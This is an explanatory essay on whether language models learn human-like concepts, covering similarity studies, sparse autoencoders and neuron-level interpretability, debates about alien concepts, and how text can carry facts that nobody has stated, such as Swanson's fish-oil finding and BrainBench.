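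An earlier study, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023), compared models with a different human product, the knowledge base Wikidata. Using 20,000 common English words, the researchers looked for a simple mapping from each model's word space to a space built from Wikidata's facts. They fitted the mapping on 16,000 words and tested it on the other 4,000. For the best model, the correct word was among the 50 nearest candidates more than 60% of the time, compared with 1.25% by chance. Larger models generally matched better. Words with four or more meanings matched less well, as expected when a model has to represent all those meanings in one place.

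More training on human text doesn't always bring a model closer to human judgements, though. Zhang and colleagues brought models closer by training them on sets of related words, but when they gave the same models extra next-token training on the same text, the match with human similarity judgements got slightly worse. They used only 2,000 sequences from each of two collections, so this is weak evidence about pretraining as a whole, where larger models usually match people better.

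### Where the match breaks down

LLaMA3-70B did worst on the odd-one-out task when people had chosen by colour or texture. When Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct a human similarity space from the model's numbers, they found the largest gaps in colour, followed by texture and shape. People learn these concepts mostly by looking, and text conveys them only in part. A similar gap appears in people blind from birth, whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people.

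Time is a more complicated case. Li, Yao and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Human perception often follows the *Weber–Fechner law*, under which equal differences seem smaller as the quantities get larger. For years, Li and colleagues apply this to the distance from a reference year R, which they set at 2025. If i and j are on the same side of R, the predicted distance between them is

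d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

The decade from 2005 to 2015 then has a length of 0.69, while the one from 1625 to 1635 has a length of 0.025. The larger models' ratings followed this pattern, and in most models it fitted better than the two alternatives the researchers tried. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the neurons in each model responded specifically to years. In some models, the average activity of these neurons was lowest for years near the present and rose for years further into the past or future.

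That looks human, but one of the alternatives also gained predictive power in the larger models: the number of character changes needed to turn one year into the other. By this measure, 1625 and 1925 are very close, because they differ by one digit. A person can see that too, but would hardly call the two years close in time. The models seem to mix a roughly human sense of distance with similarity of spelling, which matters more for a system that reads tokens.

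Models also rated future years as more alike than past ones. Li and colleagues suggest this is because texts describe few distinct events in 2310 or 2380. They also warn that models may develop alien cognitive frameworks that people can't anticipate. This is a hypothesis in their discussion, but their experiments mostly found the opposite. To support the warning, they cite Shani and others, who report that language models compress information aggressively while people keep more nuance and context.

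As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the prompts in all these comparisons get the model to form a representation of a concept, but the model may not use it when it writes ordinary text. The tests therefore support the claim that models can represent human concepts much more than the claim that models compute with them. Leo Gao's scenario, in which a small part of the network models people while most circuits use some other ontology, could produce the same scores.

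### How researchers find features

To study how a network computes, researchers have to choose which parts of it to examine. The obvious choice is the *neuron*, a unit whose output, or *activation*, is a single number for each token. But early researchers often found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same neurons.

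If a network does this, its concepts have to be unpacked before anyone can read them. The standard tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second and much simpler network. It takes the list x of activations in one layer, turns it into a longer list f whose entries are zero or positive, and tries to rebuild the original list from f. In the basic version, training lowers

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding it, the second discourages large or numerous nonzero entries, and λ sets the balance between them, so only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry, called a *feature*, corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is strongly active.

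In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Some were active on DNA sequences, others on legal language, Hebrew text or statements about nutrition. A person who didn't know which were which rated the features as far more interpretable than the neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

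A feature with a convincing label can still mislead. The formula above scores an autoencoder on how well it rebuilds activations from a few parts, whether or not the network uses those parts in its next step. Researchers who examine only the features also miss anything the rebuilt activations leave out. And if every mango in the passages used to label a feature is both golden and sweet-smelling, those passages can't show whether the feature tracks colour or smell.

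Labels also usually describe what makes a unit active rather than what the unit does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, whether the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about the Gospel writer. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". Someone who looked only at the inputs would see hacking and the Bible, and might conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

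*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for explanations of a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the network's outputs. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. An explanation in human concepts can easily be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful, as the quantum-field predictor illustrates.

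### The return to neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. This removes one reason to train an autoencoder before studying the language model.

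In October 2026, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now says the field misread that evidence. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two *poles* separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

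According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things got that way by gaining new triggers during training. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of triggers looks arbitrary, but each step made sense. Networks with fewer neurons also use broader concepts, so a small network may have one neuron for all cars while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car.

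The essay also discusses InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of the early work. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. This matters for the human-semantics prior because the classifier learned from photographs, not prose. Some of the overlap between human and model concepts that people attribute to human text may therefore come from learning about the same world, although people took the photographs and chose the labels.

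The 90% figure depends on several judgement calls, as Cammarata says. One is how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, activates strongly for Trump himself and more weakly for MAGA hats and his associates. Another is what counts as one concept. Someone who treats closely related idioms in two languages as separate concepts will get a lower figure.

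*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study, ran more systematic tests on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Research agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The judge could also use the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations. When the neuron was removed, this simulation undid 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation of those activations could undo.

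The simulation result is better evidence than the 95% figure, which comes from an easy comparison with random text. A description such as "text about ships" might distinguish text that activates a *Titanic* neuron from random text but miss most of what is specific to that neuron. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, so the model gives a wrong answer only after many of them are altered. But most of those neurons stand for something connected with the fact, so people can still make sense of how the model represents it.

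The objections so far concern the scope of these results. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% or less. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but a larger number of them (about 286,000 compared with about 14,000). In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent neatness of individual neurons came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The post doesn't test the 90% claim.

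The rising number matters even if every neuron has a good description in English. Nobody can follow 286,000 described steps for a single token, and a computation made of familiar parts may still track something people have no concept for. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition, where concepts are packed together, causes too much interference to be common in neurons. But she expects something like it in the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. So even if the neurons are easy to interpret, the residual stream could be much harder.

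On balance, the neuron findings have made it more plausible that models compute with concepts people can recognise. The neurons in these tests affect the model's predictions, so they are better evidence about its computation than a similarity table is. But people need not use every concept they can recognise. For example, they can easily understand "contexts in which the next word is John" once somebody points it out, but they don't use it to categorise things.

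### The selection problem

Methods that look for human concepts mostly find human concepts. The naming task of Xu and colleagues can include only concepts that have a word, because otherwise there would be no correct answer. Christiansen and colleagues started from a list of common English words. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activity, also looks for a human concept, because someone first has to label examples of it.

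Testing a model for human concepts can show which ones it lacks, as it did with colour, but not whether the model also has concepts that people lack. The second question matters more for the human-semantics prior. Suppose a network has 600 human concepts and 400 that no person has. If researchers test it for 500 human concepts and find them all, it scores 100%. It would get the same score if it had 40,000 nonhuman concepts, or none.

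Studies that start from the network's own neurons are much less exposed to this problem, because they don't choose what to look at from a dictionary. But the selection can return when somebody describes what the neurons do, because an investigator who expects to find "sentiment" will notice the passages that fit. In the studies from Goodfire, language models did much of the describing and judging. If the judge has the same nonhuman concepts as the model under study, it might read something into an English description that a human reader would not. Having people predict the neurons' behaviour from the same descriptions would help rule this out.

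Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, call the tendency confirmation bias. Their example is OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of film reviews. They don't think the label was bad at first glance, but it encourages people to assume that the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment, when the researchers had shown only a correlation.

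Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify a related assumption behind all interpretability research, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this conjecture the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* and argue that the research can't succeed unless it is true. If they are right, successful interpretations are some evidence for the conjecture, but failures are ambiguous, because an unexplained neuron might be beyond human understanding or the tools might be too crude. Cammarata's tools once marked a *Titanic* neuron as having unrelated functions because they analysed only the preceding words, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

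A complete inventory of a network's concepts would show how many of them are human, but producing one may take a long time. Anthropic's interpretability team tried for years to decompose models fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to read at least some of what happens inside them.

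### Alien concepts

Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M. People and machines share the concepts in H ∩ M, only people have those in H − M, and only machines have those in M − H. The paper assumes that the sets differ and does not try to measure the difference. Hewitt and colleagues also expect that careful inspection would reveal differences even in concepts that seem shared.

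A concept outside H isn't necessarily alien, since people constantly learn new concepts. The term *alien concepts* is more useful if reserved for concepts that can't be translated into human terms, or whose translation would be too long for anyone to use. Most of the odd findings above aren't alien in this sense, including the neuron for "John", which can be explained in one sentence.

Game-playing programs show that machine concepts can go beyond human ones. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised top players. Hewitt and colleagues suppose that the move reflected a general pattern on the board that people don't yet understand. In 2023, Schut and others extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to the best human players, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each held a world title. Neither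 program learned from prose, so these cases don't show that language models have such concepts.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth also treats alienness partly as a matter of length. He expects that if natural abstraction fails, human concepts will still have translations into the AI's terms, but these will be long, so developers would need very high precision to get one into a system. Yudkowsky's example of a possible alien category replaces "easy to understand" with measures of how well seven kinds of method work on a problem. He describes this category in a sentence, but a person would need to know the seven methods to apply it.

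Hewitt and colleagues doubt that human and model concepts will merge as models improve, as some people expect. One reason is that a meaningless change to one word in a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, and no one can explain why. They also argue that the two sets of concepts will differ more as systems become more capable, since a system that outperforms people presumably knows something they don't. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a system can also beat people by using familiar concepts faster, more accurately or in greater numbers. In addition, the people who learned from AlphaZero needed only to add to what they already knew.

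### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and machines develop a shared set of new words (neologisms). Some would teach human concepts to machines, and others would name machine concepts for people. The unit that correlates with sentiment, for example, would be called something like "sentiment_M", as a reminder that its boundaries may differ from those of the human concept.

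A good new word has to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth learning. "Thing" applies to everything, so it conveys little, while a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful. The learner also has to know enough already to understand the concept, which is why Schut and others chose champions as their pupils. Words are also easier to combine than long definitions. An English speaker who knows "house" can understand "houseboat", which would be hard to build from a paragraph-long definition.

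As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model takes in each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. They trained only the new words' lists, using preference data in which some answers fit a concept better than others. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied when they sampled repeatedly. Both words stood for human concepts they wanted the model to follow.

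They made a third word, "good_M", for the model's own notion of a good answer. Researchers can use it in a prompt to ask for answers that are good by the model's standards, then study the results. This helps with part of the selection problem because it doesn't assume that the model's notion of "good" matches people's. But people still had to decide that quality was worth asking about, and they won't make a word for a machine concept they don't suspect exists.

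The most direct objection is that existing language is enough, because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such descriptions may be possible but think they would be too cumbersome to use. They also acknowledge that naming a concept doesn't mean understanding it. People have referred to "move 37" since 2016 but still don't know what concept, if any, produced it.

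## How can human text carry facts that no human has stated?

If a language model learns facts or concepts in pretraining that people lack, it must learn them from text that people wrote. This is possible because people record far more than they understand. But if a part of the world left no trace in the text, the model can't learn about it from the text.

### The limit

Let θ be some regularity in the physical world, such as how a fever spreads. It affects what people record, and their records affect what ends up in text. If the text depends on θ only through those records, then

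I(θ; text) ≤ I(θ; records)

The *mutual information* I(θ; text) is the average number of bits by which reading the text reduces one's uncertainty about an unknown quantity θ. Copying, summarising or translating a record can lose information about θ but never add any, a rule called the *data processing inequality*. If no ship's log mentions the wind, no amount of training on ships' logs will reveal that a fever comes with an east wind. "Records" here include indirect evidence, such as a sailor's unexplained habit of avoiding a certain bay, if it shows up in the text.

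The inequality limits what a model can learn about θ from text to the information people recorded, whether or not anyone has compared the records or understood them. It doesn't rule out a model learning more than people have worked out.

Mutual information also ignores how much computation it takes to find something in the text, so the inequality does not distinguish what is easy to find from what is practically impossible to find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm fit into a short program, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond that program. Yet its weights hold megabytes of strategy that nobody could read off the rules. The paper therefore proposes a different measure, *epiplexity*, the amount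 of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike Shannon's information, epiplexity can increase when a computer processes the data.

### When an unstated link is worth learning

Suppose ships' logs record the position, the wind and the health of the crew for each day. The wind comes off a marsh on half the days. The logs record fever on 30% of those days and on 10% of the others, but no author notes the link.

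A model that ignores the wind does best by giving fever a probability of 20% every day, and its average surprise is 0.722 bits per entry. A model that uses the wind averages 0.881 bits on marsh days and 0.469 bits on other days, or 0.675 bits overall. Learning the link between wind and fever therefore saves 0.047 bits per entry, which is the leakage defined earlier by conditional mutual information.

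The model also has to store the rule. A standard way to weigh this cost against the saving is the *two-part code*, which adds the length of the model to the length of the data once the model has helped to compress them:

total length = L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

Here H is the model, L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe it, and x is the data. Suppose the marsh rule adds 50 bits to L(H). Over 100 entries it saves less than 5 bits, so the shortest description leaves it out. Over 10,000 entries it saves about 468 bits, so the shortest description includes it. The savings equal the added 50 bits at roughly 1,070 entries.

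This sum helps explain why a weak pattern may appear only in a large corpus, although training a network doesn't literally minimise it. How much a model must learn to apply the rule also depends on what it has already learned. The rule requires information about where the marshes are, which would be hard to learn from logs alone. A model also trained on atlases and travel books will already have learned most of it.

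As with the two mango rules, when two explanations are equally good, such as mosquitoes and bad air from the marsh, even the larger corpus can't show which is right.

### Findings that nobody has combined

In Raynaud's disease, cold causes the blood vessels in the fingers to spasm. In 1986 Don Swanson published an argument that fish oil might help. He had found 25 articles on changes that fish oil causes in the blood, and 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. Citations didn't connect the two groups, and nobody had published the conclusion that followed from combining them.

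Three years later, Swanson reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) that a clinical trial had supported the idea. The trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with the primary form, which is not caused by another disease, benefited. In 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack at one of the later visits, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. With so few patients, the trial gives only modest support for Swanson's conclusion.

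The medical literature of 1985 contained both halves of the argument. Training a language model to predict the next token in that literature would have done little to directly reward combining them, because no text yet depended on the conclusion. The model might have combined them anyway if it represented the blood changes the same way in both groups of articles.

There is some evidence that models can fail to connect facts they learned separately. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". For example, it may be able to name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. Models don't have this difficulty when the facts are in the prompt. This suggests that a model is more likely to make a connection like Swanson's if someone puts the relevant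 articles in its prompt.

### Word statistics

Words for things that are close together in space or time tend to appear together in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out what follows from this. Suppose each seasonal word i is most common at some time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

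P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If the season is the only thing that links two words, the probability of finding them together is

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

The function K, which comes from averaging over the year, depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. "December" and "January" therefore appear together more often than chance would predict, and "December" and "July" less often. The strongest pattern in a table of these differences from chance is a wave with one cycle a year. The wave has a sine part and a cosine part, and plotting one against the other puts the months in a circle.

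Karkada and colleagues prove this for simple word embeddings (one fixed list of numbers per word), and they found similar circles inside large language models. They also deleted all the co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, leaving out "May" because it has another common meaning. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" carried enough information about the season to reconstruct the circle, but the words "one" to "seventeen" did not. So a model could learn the order of the months even if people never mentioned two of them together.

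Models learn geography in a similar way. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used word embeddings to predict the coordinates of places from a published list of 39,585. The embeddings accounted for 50–59% of the variation in latitude and longitude. In the embeddings, names of places further east were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names of places further west were more similar to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words contains a coordinate, and someone who writes "centred" is unlikely to be thinking about longitude.

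The resulting map is crude, however. Most of the accuracy comes from sorting places into countries, and a predictor given only each place's country would account for 96–97% of the variation. Llama-2-7B did much better than the simple embeddings, partly because it identified which place a name meant. Its median error was 758 km on a subset of the places, compared with 2,448 km for embeddings of individual Wikipedia entries. But when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the data used to fit the predictor, every method did worse on that continent than guessing its average coordinates.

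*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a GPT model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. This may understate the model's ability, because "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red". In a related test that van Duijn and colleagues discuss, a model learned a few direction words in a grid made of text and extended them to others. This still worked when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word meant which direction.

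In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models how similar colours, sounds and other sensations were. The answers reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral in which people arrange musical pitches. The researchers treat the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains.

But some of what people perceive never gets into text. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) points out that writers rarely mention obvious colours. They seldom have reason to say that snow is white, for example, because everyone knows it. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports that models may also struggle to judge how strongly a word on its own is tied to the senses, although training on some human ratings can help.

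People already know the order of the months and where Paris is, and have written both down many times. Researchers chose such facts because they can check the answers. The experiments establish that this kind of information can reach a model without anyone stating it. A regularity that nobody knows about could reach a model in the same way, but researchers would have no reference to check it against.

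### Logs, tables and game records

People's documents also include material they didn't compose, such as barometer readings, server logs and lists of chess moves. Somebody who copies a week of tide heights into a forum post passes on information about the moon's motion, whether or not they know what causes tides. The instrument, not the person's understanding, limits how precise that information is.

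A model can learn facts from game records that the records don't state. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small network that researchers trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

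The way people arrange a record also affects what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Both orders contain the same Shannon information. The games were harder to predict with the position first, but the networks extracted more structure from them, presumably because they had to work out how a game could have reached that position. The difference disappeared when the networks had little computing power.

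A network trained on records of what people do can still learn a patchy picture of the world. In another experiment in the textbook, networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But they failed when the researchers introduced valid detours, and their predictions implied a street map with many impossible streets and flyovers. Similarly, an Othello network trained on championship games failed tests of whether its picture of the game was coherent, while one trained on random games passed. Random play reaches many positions that good players avoid. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well, but its predictions implied a law of force that, unlike Newton's, didn't carry over to new problems.

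Some pasted material contains nothing to learn beyond its format. For example, a configuration file full of random passwords is long and hard to predict, but no amount of training on it would make a model better at guessing the next password.

### Outcomes and habits

An author can report an outcome without knowing what caused it. A gardener might write that the beans failed this year and mention a new fence of treated timber elsewhere in the post. If thousands of gardeners do the same, a model may be able to connect the fences with the failed beans. The fever logs work the same way, and so do the results sections of scientific papers, which often report measurements nobody could have predicted.

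This depends on people mentioning both the cause and the outcome. They tend to report failures more than ordinary years, and they leave out details that seem irrelevant. If nobody thinks fences matter to beans, few gardeners will mention their fences, and the link may never get into the text.

Other regularities come from writers' habits that the writers themselves couldn't describe. Barenholtz tested this on human-written comments labelled with 27 emotions, using only the average of each comment's word embeddings. Given one comment that expressed a particular emotion and one that didn't, this method ranked the first higher about 80% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Leaving out every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one percentage point. The writers' other words therefore also indicated what they felt, though few of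 them could have said which words did so.

People's mistakes can be regular too. Someone who misremembers a date doesn't know they are wrong, but a model has a lower loss if it predicts the wrong date they will write. So it may learn which errors people make without making them itself.

### Can predicting text be harder than writing it?

Mistakes of this kind are one of several examples in Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which responds to the claim that a model trained on human text has no use for abilities that people lack. Yudkowsky argues that this claim confuses writing a text with predicting it.

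A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8633, 89, 97". The author only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right reaches 8633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. It can then get 97 by division. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring the product requires an enormous amount of computation.

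A chemist writing a results section can read a number off an instrument, but a model has to predict the number from the description of the experiment. News reports are similar, since the reporter learns what happened before writing about it. A writer can also spend an hour on a rap verse, while the model has a fixed number of processing steps for each token.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is different from being a human, and harder, so it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as people do. This directly challenges the human-semantics prior. One reader objected that the essay describes the task but draws a conclusion about the trained model. Another pointed out that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. On this view, any differences between human and machine thinking must come from their data, architecture and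 limits, not from the difficulty of the task.

Yudkowsky replied that the essay was meant to refute only the claim that imitating human text can't lead to more than human ability. That narrower argument is sound, because the loss keeps rewarding better predictions even after a model predicts as well as a person. But we can infer little from this about which concepts the model will use.

### What a limited predictor leaves out

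Other commenters doubted that real models would learn to predict such difficult strings, because they can lower the loss more easily on so much other text. A network might memorise a list of prime products that it saw several times, or learn what such lists look like and treat the digits as noise.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of cryptographic random-number generators looks almost completely random to any observer with realistic computing power, and has almost no structure for that observer to learn, even though a short program produces it. Cracking the generator would take far too much computation to be worth the few bits that a language model could save on the rare pages where such output appears.

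This is a good answer to the prime number example but a weaker one to the example of results sections. Partial progress towards factoring a large number does little to help a model predict the factors. But partial knowledge of chemistry improves its guess about a boiling point, so it can lower its loss gradually as it learns more.

Experiments with *cellular automata* show both situations. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that switch on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the networks quickly learned to predict it as well as possible. Under another they made no progress, and under a third they kept improving with more computing power. The three programs that generated the data were almost equally simple.

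They also found that a network can learn a procedure that the source of its data never used. They generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, then showed the network only part of the table. The network learned to estimate the missing part from the symbols it had seen so far. The program that generated the sequences had the whole table, so it never had to estimate anything. A mystery writer likewise chooses the murderer at the start, while a model has to work out the name from the clues.

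Limited computing power can lead a predictor to form new concepts. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how cells on a grid live and die. An observer who can't calculate every cell predicts better by recognising *gliders*, small patterns that travel across the grid, and learning what happens when they collide. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but people noticed and named them, so in this case a limited predictor would have reason to form a concept that people also find useful.

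### Facts about the world or about descriptions of it

Some philosophers would object that a model trained only on text learns nothing about marshes and fevers, because it has only patterns in how people use those words. Stevan Harnad compared this problem to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates the problem for language models, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols.

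In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to impersonate one of the people using it. It manages small talk but can't help when the other person asks how to fight off a bear. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) likewise argues that models have no direct access to the world and rely on content that people have already given meaning.

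One reply is that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text conveys. Another is that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that knowledge can serve as evidence for further knowledge no matter how one acquired it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models refer to the world, particularly those trained on human feedback, and that adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

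Much of this dispute doesn't affect what text can carry. The mutual information between a fever and a set of logs is the same whether or not the model's representation of "fever" refers to anything. The octopus may also have failed simply because the messages on the cable contained very little about bears. Years of detailed reports of bear attacks would have let it give much better advice, even if Bender and Koller were right that it didn't understand any of the words.

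The dispute matters more for judging a model's discoveries that no human has stated. Floridi and colleagues count an answer as sound only if a suitably idealised person could have drawn it from reliable human sources. They count any other answer as a hallucination, even if it is true. Swanson's conclusion would be sound by this standard, since a person who read both sets of articles could reach it. A correct pattern too complicated for any real person to derive would be a hallucination, unless the idealised person is so capable that the standard excludes very little.

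Learning about the world also differs in practice from learning about records of it. Suppose some captains wrote "fever" in their logs when their sailors were drunk, to spare them a flogging, and sailors drank most in the ports beside the marshes. A model could predict the entries well and still be wrong about the disease. Hospital registers might help expose the error, since doctors had no reason to cover for drunken sailors. Without such records, more logs of the same kind would make the model more confident without correcting the error.

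## How much unstated knowledge have models recovered from text?

A test of unstated knowledge could measure any of several abilities. Take the ships' logs in which fever follows the wind off a marsh. A model has *recovered* the link if it predicts more fever on days when the wind blows off the marsh. It can *use* the link if it advises a captain to anchor elsewhere. It can *state* the link if it answers "the wind off the marsh" when asked what makes the sailors ill. Models often have one of these abilities without the others.

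To test whether a model has recovered unstated knowledge, researchers need to know the right answer, but the training text must not contain it. They mostly do this by using only text written before the answer was discovered, or by inventing a fact and leaving it unstated in the text.

### Promising materials and altered abstracts

An early success came from materials science. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan and colleagues used about 3.3 million abstracts to train word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. To find new *thermoelectrics*, materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity, they compared each material's list with the list for "thermoelectric". A material could rank high without ever appearing beside that word, because it appeared beside the same terms for electronic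 properties as known thermoelectrics did.

To test this on past data, they built 18 more versions, each using only abstracts from before a certain year, and took the top 50 unstudied materials from each. Within five years, researchers had studied these as thermoelectrics about eight times as often as randomly chosen unstudied materials. The ratio fell to about three when the comparison included only materials with a band gap, an electronic property that a specialist would look for anyway. The top five from the version using pre-2009 abstracts included CuGaTe₂, a good thermoelectric first reported in 2012.

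The abstracts therefore contained a useful pattern that nobody had written down, but it's less clear what the pattern described. A material counted as a success if scientists later studied it, so the embeddings may partly have reflected where the field was heading. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, improved predictions of discoveries by up to 400% by also modelling which scientists were in a position to make them, so the improvement came from information about people rather than materials. They could also use the method to search for promising hypotheses that few scientists were likely to think of.

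BrainBench, a test from 2024, measures how well people and language models predict experimental results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues took recent abstracts and made a second version of each with a different outcome, such as activity in a brain region going down instead of up. Neuroscientists picked the real version 63.4% of the time and language models averaged 81.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers counted the version whose text the model predicted better as its choice, so the models didn't have to explain their answers.

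Love's group looked for signs that the models had succeeded by memorising the abstracts, and found none. The models also did much worse when given only the sentences that reported the result, so they were using the background and methods. But an altered abstract may read slightly less naturally than a real one, which could help a model pick the real one without knowing which result is true.

The group's follow-up studies suggest that this kind of prediction doesn't require a large model. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) matched the experts after training on neuroscience papers. Other models did about as well when the group trained them on the same literature written backwards, which suggests that a model can recover patterns in results without processing the text as people do.

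### Facts hidden in scattered hints

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could put such a pattern into words, which BrainBench can't show. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extra training, or *fine-tuning*, on the distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". No document named the place, and a single distance fits a whole circle of places on the map. Afterwards, with none of the distances in the prompt, the models could often answer that City 50337 was Paris, and that it was in France.

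In another test, each training document reported a single flip of a coin. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, knowing this lowers the average prediction loss by only 0.119 bits per flip compared with assuming the coin is fair. The models could still report which way a coin was biased. After training on only individual input-output pairs from a mathematical function, they could also write out its definition and compute its inverse.

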